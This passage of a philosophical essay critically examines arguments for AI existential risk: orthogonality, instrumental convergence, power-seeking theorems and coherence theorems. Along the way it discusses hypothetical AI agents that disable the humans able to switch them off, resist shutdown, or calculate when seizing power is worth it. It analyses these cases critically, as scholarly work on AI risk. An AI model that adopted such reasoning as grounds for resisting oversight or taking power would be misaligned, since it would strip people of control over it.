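One of the two authors posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI risk, and asked for criticism. A commenter there retold the Go example with a human player. In this version, you learn that everybody you love is in a secret prison, that the people around you are simulated characters who aren't conscious, and that the prisoners will be tortured forever unless white wins a certain game of Go. You would bribe black's player, make sure that nobody could switch you off, gather as much power as you could, and ignore anyone who said that some things matter more than Go. You could do all this with ordinary human intelligence. The story undercuts the idea that anyone who thinks this way must be unable to reflect. It does not show that a mind could care about Go for its own sake, because you care about the prisoners.

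Another commenter, a convinced moral realist, granted that a paperclip maximizer could discover that making paperclips is wrong, but asked how that would change its behaviour. Müller and Cannon had suggested that a defender of the orthogonality thesis might have to fall back on relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. But a moral realist can still accept the thesis, provided they do not believe that knowing a moral truth compels people to act on it.

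A commenter objected that most people who worry about AI risk say superintelligent AI *could* be out of human control, not that it *would* be. The author accepted that the argument might not need "would", and later restated it so that its main premise describes a single system that is out of human control and could have any goals. Müller and Cannon's concern is then that no system could meet both conditions. In this version the inference is valid, and the objection is that the premise is doubtful.

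By Stoneham's standard, Häggström does not equivocate, because he gives reasons for both premises while using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. His reasons may fail if the Tall Order is true, but he would then be mistaken about ethics rather than confusing two meanings of a word. Müller and Cannon do establish that a defender cannot support the premise about control by imagining a broad, humanlike mind and the premise about goals by imagining a chess program. A defender who relied on those two pictures, with no account of how one system could fit both, would be equivocating. Müller and Cannon end by saying that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument.

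### From "possible" to "likely"

A claim that AI "poses an existential risk" is true whether the probability is one in a billion or nine in ten. Häggström acknowledges this and puts his own estimate for the next hundred years at around 10%, which he defends elsewhere. Other people are less careful, and their arguments can go wrong even though every noun keeps its meaning.

Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses AI risk advocates in the effective altruism movement of sliding between three claims:

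- The motte is that it is "theoretically possible to pair almost any motivation set with high intelligence".
- The "inner bailey" is that "there's a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly and non-benign".
- The "outer bailey" is that "we should expect almost no relationship, if any, between intelligence and motivations", which is supposed to make it extremely unlikely that AI will turn out to share human goals.

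These all concern the same subject and differ only in strength. The test works just as well here, with "can", "probably will" and "almost certainly will" as the meanings to try. Suppose someone argues that superintelligent AI will probably be hostile because of the orthogonality thesis. If the thesis means that such an AI *can* have almost any goal, there are decent reasons to believe it, but the conclusion does not follow. If it means that the AI probably *will* have a bad goal, the conclusion follows, but the premise needs evidence that the arguments for possibility do not provide. One commenter borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: people could in principle give cars any goals, but that tells us next to nothing about the goals cars will actually have.

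Bostrom's words "possible" and "could" fit the motte. The trouble comes from his description of intelligence and goals as "orthogonal axes". In statistics, many people understand "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated", and a reader who does so will conclude that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, which is the outer bailey, without anyone having argued for it.

Cooper makes the same complaint, with a stronger case, about *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. The paper first explains "orthogonal" as "varying independently of each other, to some extent", when discussing the ethics of highly intelligent people. This describes how two things vary among people who have actually lived. A few lines later, the paper states the thesis in Bostrom's words, as a claim about what is possible "in principle". A careful reader can keep the two claims apart, but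 the paper makes them easy to confuse. Cooper does not think either author meant to mislead.

The label "strong orthogonality" adds to the confusion. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a basic form, that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist, from a strong form, that such an agent involves no extra difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal itself. The strong form is about difficulty, and people may never build such an agent even if it would be no harder to build. Defending strong orthogonality therefore does not commit someone to either of Cooper's baileys. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour intelligence itself will have an advantage. This is compatible with the motte and contradicts the outer bailey, but it is not reassuring, because the winning goals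 are not expected to be good for humans.

### Does anyone make the slide?

Cooper's evidence that people accept the stronger reading of the orthogonality thesis includes conversations and two small polls. When Cooper expressed doubts about the level of risk, advocates repeated Bostrom's line about orthogonal axes as if it were a reason to expect bad goals. In one poll, 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Cooper acknowledges that people may have misread the first poll and that an early comment probably influenced the second. Cooper estimates that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis accept the stronger reading, which is close to admitting ignorance.

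The published examples are better, though uneven. A paper on food supplies after global catastrophes describes an AI's goals as "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom in support, so it seems to use the possibility thesis to support a stronger claim. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that the AI in a scenario he associates with Bostrom's book would "almost certainly" not share humanity's aims, but he does not derive this from orthogonality in the quoted passage. The AI safety educator Robert Miles asks why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of goals without a specific reason to think we will. He comes close to stating a bridge premise, that without such a reason we should treat an AI's goal as a random draw.

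A simple model shows how much depends on that premise. Let *f* be the fraction of possible goals that humans could live with, and let *s* be the probability that developers succeed in giving the AI one of them on purpose. If they fail, suppose that the AI's goal is random. The probability of an acceptable goal is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*.

If *f* is one in a million, this is almost exactly *s*. The AI will probably be fine if *s* is 90%, and probably won't be if *s* is 10%. The dispute over how likely a catastrophe is concerns *s*, but the orthogonality thesis, even combined with the idea that good goals are rare, gives us a view only about *f*.

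Steven Byrnes, who later argued that superintelligence would be ruthless by default, makes a similar point in the comments on Cooper's post. He is willing to say that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated across all possible intelligent algorithms, but he thinks an AI built by human programmers is much less likely to have a goal chosen at random. He sees the "real" orthogonality thesis as the motte, and thinks that showing AI is hard to align takes further arguments, such as instrumental convergence or the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we care about once a system optimizes for it. He agrees that "orthogonality, therefore alignment is hard" is a bad argument, but doubts that many people make it. Cooper replies that the worry was about the much larger group of people who donate money, choose careers and advise others, not about experts. One reader then wrote that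 until reading the post, they had thought the thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned.

This disagreement is partly about a word. Chalmers suggests in *Verbal Disputes* that a dispute is verbal if it arises wholly from disagreement about what an expression means, so it should disappear once the parties settle the meaning. If Cooper and Byrnes agreed to use "orthogonality thesis" only for the claim about possibility, they would agree that the thesis doesn't make a bad outcome likely. They would still disagree about how many people think it makes one likely, which a larger and better poll could settle.

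Another exchange in the comments concerns an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had put to the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky argued from orthogonality, instrumental convergence and rapid gains in capability to the conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. A commenter objected that these steps show only that AI will not *necessarily* be aligned. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky had written immediately afterwards that there were "further reasons" why the problem might be hard to solve, and the commenter admitted to not having seen this. The excerpt had made part of a longer argument look like the whole. However, its claim that AI "by default" does harmful things is ambiguous. One reader took "by default" to mean "unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it". Cooper found the phrase unclear, because people might routinely build AI systems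 with limited aims, and then things would also go well by default.

Several commenters said that the weak thesis is still useful against people who assume that a very intelligent AI would automatically be kind. One participant replied that nobody sane has ever thought misaligned AI was logically impossible. But Müller and Cannon doubt that a general intelligence could have just any goal, and Häggström concedes that the Tall Order would prove them largely right. The motte is therefore less trivial than Cooper's label suggests, and Cooper allows that it might be false.

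The ambiguity in "orthogonality" matters for some conclusions and not others. To rebut the view that intelligence guarantees kindness, a defender needs only the claim that a highly intelligent AI could have unkind goals, so it makes no difference if other people hear something stronger. If the thesis is the only support for saying that AI will probably be hostile, the argument fails on either reading, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the weaker claim and the stronger claim has no evidence behind it. The defender then needs a separate reason to think that developers will fail to give AI the goals they intend.

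## Weak and strong versions of instrumental convergence

Byrnes named instrumental convergence as one of the further arguments that a case for AI risk needs. It also comes in weak and strong versions, and Bostrom's 2012 definition joins two of them in one sentence with the word "implying". The first half is about how useful certain subgoals are, and the second is about whether agents will pursue them.

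### Three claims under one name

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two halves and adds a third claim, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: many kinds of intelligent agent would be likely to pursue several of the same things.
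- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many kinds of intelligent agent would be likely to pursue several of the same things to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad has no doubt that money would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit needs the premise that when something is useful to an agent, the agent will usually have no other concern strong enough to stop it from pursuing it. The agent must also be the sort that acts on its goals.

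Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, which is Goal Pursuit on a small scale. Far fewer people rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. To reach Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a defender has to add the premise that many AI agents would want power on that scale and would accept disempowering humanity to get it. The bank robbery example shows that neither claim can be assumed, though it doesn't show that AI systems would share Thorstad's scruples.

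Defenders often try to supply the missing premise by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires much worse misalignment, such as a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment or values another goal so highly that achieving it could outweigh the loss. He grants that training can go wrong. In one experiment, an agent that lost reward for every dry tomato it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks no known example comes close to the required degree. Some of his evidence comes from asking a chatbot what it would do, which is a weak guide to how a system would behave with real power.

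The name "instrumental convergence" is used for more than one claim. Thorstad notes that several recent definitions, including those of Leonard Dung and of Adam Bales and colleagues, claim only that certain subgoals are useful for achieving many different goals. A writer who uses one of these definitions and then concludes that AI would seize power has skipped both of the steps in between, and a reader may not notice because the name stays the same.

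Bostrom stated the stronger claims openly. In the same 2012 paper, he wrote that a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. His 2014 book called existential catastrophe the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence, a passage that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow discusses in *Instrumental Convergence?*. A critic can fairly say that Bostrom uses the word "implying" in place of an argument. That objection concerns an invalid step, and the critic would need much more evidence to show that Bostrom retreated to the weaker claims and then returned to the stronger ones.

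Even the usefulness claim has critics, at least for some items on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents have no general tendency to preserve their goals, because abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to do what the agent's remaining goals require. If that is right, survival and resources could still be convergent goals even though goal preservation is not.

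### The coffee robot

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and several well-known AI researchers joined the argument in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces that discussion.

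Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, answered with a toy problem. An agent with no hatred or survival instinct gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the best plan must include pressing the button. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1% chance of intervening, the expected reward is 0.99 for an agent that ignores the button and 1 for an agent that presses it. With a chance of one in a million the gap is tiny, but pressing still gives the higher expected reward.

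LeCun replied that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. If the safeguard is a penalty of 5 for disabling a human, pressing the button is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent does not press it. LeCun compared worrying about AI without safeguards to worrying about cars without brakes. He added that people could correct an objective when problems appeared, or build a second machine to stop the first.

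Zador objected that attacking humans would be risky for any robot that was not all-powerful, and that an all-powerful one could protect itself in other ways, such as with a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. To the rest of the objection, he replied that his claim was about the problem as he had defined it, and that changing the problem did not refute it.

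Alex Turner, who was working on a mathematical theory of power-seeking at the time, later called the debate "really, really confused". He thought the participants had failed to identify the question they should have been debating, which was how probable it is that seeking power is an agent's best policy, or that training will teach the agent to seek power, given a particular environment and what we believe about the agent's possible objectives. Russell, LeCun and Zador could all have been right, because Russell had fixed one environment and one objective, which made his answer certain, while LeCun and Zador were thinking of the environments and objectives that real engineers would choose.

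Russell's proof shows that an agent can have an incentive to disable a human even if nobody gave it a desire for power or survival. This is a good answer to the claim that machines will be safe as long as nobody builds in a drive to dominate. In Thorstad's terms, the proof gives one instance of Goal Realization and, since the agent acts optimally by assumption, one instance of Goal Pursuit. It doesn't show how many other goals and situations are like this one. The result also depends on the button carrying no penalty, as the example with a penalty of 5 shows.

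In the thread, LeCun quoted a stronger claim from an earlier *Vanity Fair* interview, in which Russell said that a machine with any goal has a reason to preserve itself, and that if you threaten it on its way to the coffee, "it's going to kill you". A critic might see the toy problem as the motte and the interview as the bailey, but Russell also argued in the thread for the missing premise, that the standard way of building AI is to give it a fixed objective and that people keep leaving important things out. His example was Facebook, which used to maximize clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective. Russell took this as proof that competent people do choose the wrong objective. He added that the platform was presumably still optimizing some fixed objective, and that nobody could switch it off because it belonged to a large company built to maximize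 profit.

During the argument, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said he thought it came down to whether people can get the values of such machines right. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell would not accept even the remaining 0.1% of existential risk. Because that disagreement is about engineering and how much risk to tolerate, a proof about a coffee-fetching robot cannot resolve it.

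### What the 2021 theorem proves

Turner answered his own question with a theorem. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues 2019, published in final form in 2021) models an agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations (states), the moves available in each state, and a number for each state (its reward). The agent collects a state's reward whenever it is in that state, so the rewards represent its goal. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible.

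In one small example from the paper, which Thorstad also uses, an agent makes one irreversible choice. It can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room has an upper and a lower spot. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either spot indefinitely or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower spot but has to leave the upper one after each visit.

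Suppose that only the long-run average reward matters, and that the agent gets 3 for being shut down, 2 for either spot on the left and 1 for either spot on the right. This agent shuts itself down. Now keep the five numbers and shuffle them among the five places. If shutdown swaps its 3 for a 1 from the right room, the agent goes right and stays there. There are 30 ways of arranging 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and they come out like this:

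| Choice | Arrangements in which it is the single best choice | Best long-run reward available, averaged over all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Right room | 12 | 2.3 |
| Left room | 9 | 2.05 |
| Shutdown | 6 | 1.8 |

The other three arrangements are ties. Shutdown does badly because a single place seldom gets the highest number. The right room does best because the agent can make full use of either spot.

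In the theorem, "most" refers to this kind of count, taken over all the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards, or beliefs about what the rewards might be, among the states. Suppose one move leads to everything another move offers, under different labels and perhaps with something extra. If the environment has the right symmetries, at least as many shuffles favour the first move as favour the second. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position in a similar way, as roughly the reward an agent could expect to get from there, averaged over the goals it might have. The last column of the table is a simple version of this measure.

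The result is more general than Russell's because it covers many goals. It supports Goal Realization and also a form of Goal Pursuit for optimal agents, if every reshuffling of a goal is equally likely. The result does not mention humans, so the paper extends it to them with a conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. The paper also cautions that its results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

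So the paper stated both the narrower claim and the gap between it and the conclusion that worries people. The title is less carefully worded. A commenter on LessWrong complained that the title could make readers think the paper proves a core argument for AI risk, and thought an earlier version had already given one prominent sceptic that impression. Turner replied that he had hedged more than almost anyone.

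Another critic had told Turner that it was misguided to study optimal policies, because the best possible policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and no trained system will come near it. Turner eventually agreed, and wrote that not listening had been a serious error. A 2022 sequel drops the assumption of optimality and requires only that someone could redirect the agent toward different outcomes by changing a setting, such as its reward. Turner made this correction openly, whereas someone who equivocates retreats quietly from a claim and later returns to it.

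### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad's premise-shifting objection is that the theorem supports the wrong part of the argument. He thinks the theorem mainly shows that an AI trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off. This would help answer someone who says we could simply pull the plug, but it assumes that the AI is trying to disempower humanity, which Catastrophic Goal Pursuit was supposed to establish. Showing that the agent seeks "power" in the technical sense doesn't establish this either, because that only means putting itself in a good position to achieve its goals, which an agent that wants to save the whales would also do.

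This slightly understates the theorem, which also applies to agents with harmless goals. If a sheep-counting AI resists being switched off, its owners have a problem even though it doesn't aim to harm humanity. Still, resisting shutdown is far less serious than permanently disempowering everyone, and the paper offers only its conjecture to connect the two.

Another objection uses a construction that Thorstad calls Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything in either room, and by the theorem's own reasoning, going there is optimal for most reward functions. For example, if Dreamland has 100 states, the two rooms have four spots between them, and a single reward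 is equally likely to be in any of these 104 places, the agent prefers Dreamland about 96% of the time.

A defender could accept this result, but then we could remove the danger just by offering our AI systems a Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has sympathy for this second answer, but it gives up counting states, which was the reason for thinking that agents avoid shutdown. The best reply is probably that agents care about the external world, which counting sheep changes as little as being switched off does. That is plausible for many AI systems, but it is an assumption about what they want, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need so few such assumptions.

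Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about what a particular agent will do by shuffling rewards, since an agent acts on the goals it has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

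The bridge premise here is that training could easily have produced the shuffled goals instead of the intended ones. The theorem cannot establish this premise because it does not model training. The premise resembles the assumption, in the dispute over orthogonality, that an AI's goal is a random draw whenever its developers fail to choose it. Readers will find the shuffles informative if they think developers have very little control over the goals that emerge, but not if they think training works fairly well.

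Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, not that it is false. A critic who cites him as showing that AI will not seek power would also be moving from a weak claim to a strong one.

### When seizing power would be worth it

Carlsmith has since set out in detail what it would take for an AI to choose to seize power. The AI would have to make plans, act on them consistently and consider takeover as an option. It would also have to care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful. For example, a takeover that takes a month would not help an AI that has to deliver coffee within five minutes.

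Even then, it would need to prefer its best plan for taking over to its best peaceful alternative. One can write this as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the attempt succeeds, *S* the value to the AI of succeeding, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means, *F* the value of failing, and *B* the value of the best peaceful alternative. A takeover is worth attempting if

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*.

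Bostrom describes an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made one paperclip. Suppose it is already 99.9% sure, so *B* is 0.999. Success would make it certain, so *S* is 1, and people would destroy the paperclip after a failed attempt, so *F* is 0. The AI should attempt a takeover only if *p* is above 99.9%. Suppose another AI wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to make a thousand peacefully or a billion after a takeover. If failure would leave it with none, it should attempt a takeover whenever *p* is above one in a million. Power is useful to both AIs, so Goal Realization does not distinguish between them.

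Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments avoid these calculations by assuming an AI so capable that it could take over easily and in many different ways. With *p* close to 1, even a slight preference for the result is enough to motivate a takeover, and the AI can probably find a route that none of its scruples forbid. He finds this situation very scary. But if the assumption is even somewhat too strong, whether the AI would attempt a takeover depends on how ambitious it is, what it refuses to do, and how good its alternatives are. One commenter argued that many AIs would do better to sell their labour and buy what they wanted, since war is expensive and the losers may be shut down.

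Carlsmith's 2021 report had already made the narrower claim that an AI with problematic objectives would generally have incentives to gain power "other things equal", and it gave separate premises for the later steps. The report was carefully worded, but some of the reasoning came later. Carlsmith now calls it "somewhat guilty" of passing too quickly over the trade-offs an AI would face.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's reply to critics raises the same question about how strong the claim is. They had listed instrumental convergence among several reasons to doubt that people will succeed in aligning very powerful AI. One critic, Rory Svarc, objected that conflict does not entail destruction. Countries often have conflicting goals and seek power over one another, but they do not usually wipe each other out.

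Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this point, but answer that they had claimed only a limited probability that alignment will fail, and that convergence needs to account for just a few percentage points of it. This seems consistent with their original paper rather than a retreat from it, since Svarc himself had acknowledged that the paper did not call successful alignment extremely unlikely.

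They then give two reasons conflict might turn into destruction. Countries deter each other because each can seriously damage the other, but humans might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. People might also treat AI systems badly, by constantly replacing them and taking the products of their work. In the inequality, humanity's weakness raises *p* and bad treatment lowers *B*. Both claims are further premises that a critic can examine, and neither follows from the usefulness of power.

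### Useful compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin finds a gap in the usefulness claim. He reads Bostrom as arguing that an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes its goals, and that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise and asks what "promotes" means in the second.

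Sharadin concludes that any claim that an action promotes a goal has to specify an alternative. Doing A *rather than* B promotes a goal if the goal is more probable given A than given B. Always comparing an action with doing nothing fails because it implies that doing nothing can never promote a goal. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who is certain to get the job unless he does something, such as sending an email to ask about it. Doing nothing is then the best thing he can do for his goal. Sharadin finds similar problems with other fixed comparisons.

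He uses a man called Brett to show what goes wrong when someone leaves out the comparison. For almost any goal Brett might have, eating human flesh for dinner gives him a better chance of achieving it than eating poison. Without mentioning the poison, someone could claim that Brett has a reason to eat people whatever his goals are. But we need to worry about Brett only if he is likely to face a choice between the two.

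The same distinction applies to resources. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none would help with almost any goal, but an AI would rarely have only those two options. It would be dangerous for an AI to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts, but Sharadin denies that this helps with almost any goal. If he wants a stick of gum, a dollar is as useful to him as a million. A defender of instrumental convergence who shows that extreme amounts are more useful than none, and then relies on their being more useful than moderate amounts, has equivocated, even though "useful" seems to mean the same thing throughout.

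Someone could reply to the gum example as Bostrom does about the paperclip. A million dollars would let Sharadin hire someone to check that the shop was open, which might make him slightly more likely to get the gum. But such a tiny gain gives him only a tiny reason to seek the money, and Sharadin suspects that any dangerous reasons of this kind are very weak. His argument has less force against goals with no natural limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A defender of instrumental convergence could avoid it by claiming that AI systems will tend to have goals like that, but Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without any claim about what AI systems will want.

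### Agents with unknown goals

Gallow also asks how much follows if we know nothing about an agent's desires. He calls the agent Sia and assumes that she follows standard expected utility theory. He finds biases in what she will choose, but no guarantees, and the biases conflict about seeking power. If an early move leaves Sia with more choices later, more of her possible plans begin with that move, so her favourite plan is somewhat more likely to be among them. But those plans also leave more to chance, which makes her somewhat less likely to choose them. Gallow says he has "no idea which of these biases will win out".

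His caution has begun to appear in work that relies on instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about AI agents that might treat human override as a drawback, builds on Bostrom's definition but also mentions Gallow's finding that random desires lead only to biases. This lets readers see how strong a conclusion the borrowed premise can support.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is the most careful defence of the premise. Tarsney wrote it partly in response to Gallow and partly in response to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose preferences we know almost nothing about. No outcome is more likely than any other to be its favourite, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and it is not indifferent to everything. He calls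 a goal weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose it as not, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than not, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to choose it.

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. Suppose one restaurant serves everything another does, plus a few extra dishes. A diner with unknown tastes is more likely to choose the larger menu, but some diners won't care, because their favourite dish is on both. Extra options of this kind are therefore strictly but not absolutely convergent. More money might be different, if it would at least slightly improve an agent's chances of getting what it wants, no matter what that is. Any agent with preferences would then choose to have it, and Tarsney proves that this kind of power is absolutely convergent.

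But most real choices involve trade-offs, and he also proves that no ranking by power can settle all of them. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 3 in 12, with 1 in 12 for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of a good result instead of 11 in 12. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 3 in 12 chance instead of 1 in 9. Unless we know something about the agent's goals, we can't say which option it is more likely to take.

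For Tarsney, the practical importance of convergence therefore depends on how much power is available. Nearly every agent of the kind he describes would be tempted to seek power if it had a good chance of gaining the ability to bring about almost any outcome it liked, unless it was already very well off without power or would lose a great deal by trying. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can get close to absolute power, we can infer relatively little from the same mathematics. Carlsmith reached much the same view through a different argument.

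Tarsney also distinguishes gaining power from taking it away from others. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. People and AI systems that want different things and refuse to defer would have to compete, but he leaves it to other researchers to work out when one agent has reason to disempower another.

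Tarsney defends a weaker claim than the one in the headlines, but he isn't retreating to it, because he says near the beginning, "My aim is just to partially vindicate one premise of that argument." He names the other premises, including the difficulty of alignment, and says he is not sure how much weight to give the whole argument. At the end he repeats that he has given no reason to think real AI systems will have random goals. He never asserts that AI will take over, so a critic who asked him to defend that claim would be asking him to defend someone else's position.

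Tarsney's results also depend on the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility. He treats this as an account of what it means to be good at pursuing one's goals, whatever they are. He is sceptical of the coherence arguments for expecting advanced AI to maximize expected utility.

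## What coherence theorems prove and what was concluded from them

Tarsney's scepticism about coherence arguments puts him at odds with a long tradition in AI safety. Since about 2007, writers on AI risk have cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must either maximize expected utility or act against its own interests. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley looks up the theorems they cite and finds that none of them proves this. He reconstructs the argument as follows:

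1. There are theorems which show that, unless an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The person who pays for three swaps and ends up with the same apple has followed a dominated strategy. People who accept the conclusion usually add that expected utility maximizers are likely to seek power and resist shutdown.

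Thornley denies the first premise and can show that people asserted it. In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro wrote that an agent can avoid vulnerabilities only if its preferences are "representable by a utility function". A later post summed up its case as "using alternate decision theories is bad for your wealth".

### What the theorems establish

The best known of these results is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It is about preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four conditions, or axioms:

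- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble on X to the same gamble on Y, provided both pay the same thing when the gamble fails.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

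The theorem is that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. If the holiday has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, and she is indifferent between the bicycle and a 40% chance of the holiday, then the bicycle has a utility of 0.4. Without completeness, there might be no such number. She might prefer the bicycle to any chance below 30%, prefer any chance above 60% to the bicycle, and have no view about the chances in between.

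If an agent violates an axiom, the theorem implies that no utility function represents its preferences, but not that the agent will suffer a loss. Showing that it will requires a money-pump argument, which describes a series of trades that the agent would accept and that would leave it worse off by its own standards. Such an argument depends on assumptions about how the agent would respond to the trades, and those may be false.

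The other results that people have called coherence theorems also fall short of the first premise:

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Preferences that meet certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility | Any connection to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs violate the rules of probability can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
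| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for suitable probabilities | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it concerns dominated strategies. One of Thornley's critics proposed a corrected premise: an agent that has complete, transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximizing expected utility. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem. To use it in the argument about AI, a defender would need the further premise that advanced agents will have complete and transitive preferences.

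### Completeness and the money pump

Completeness rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps. An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent or may have a preferential gap, and Thornley distinguishes these by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give them one. Completeness can look trivial because an agent that has to choose between two things will choose one of them, and it seems indifferent if it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. But such an agent may have a preferential gap instead.

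The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump that appears to leave agents with gaps worse off, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. Let A be the egg with the dollar, A− the egg without it, and B the album. You prefer A to A−, but have no preference between B and either of them. You start with A, and a dealer offers to swap it for B. You don't mind, so you accept. The dealer then offers to swap B for A−, and you accept for the same reason. You now have the egg without the dollar, although you could have kept both and knew from the start what the dealer would offer.

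However, your preferences never forced you to accept the second swap. Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences could follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. You turned down A when you took the album, and you prefer A to A−, so under this policy you would refuse the second swap. You end up with the album, which you don't consider worse than what you started with.

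Thornley argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose an agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. For the policy to conflict with its preferences, the agent would have to prefer A to B, so that the policy ruled out B, and also prefer B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer A to C as well. Both remaining options would be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this would have kept A. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

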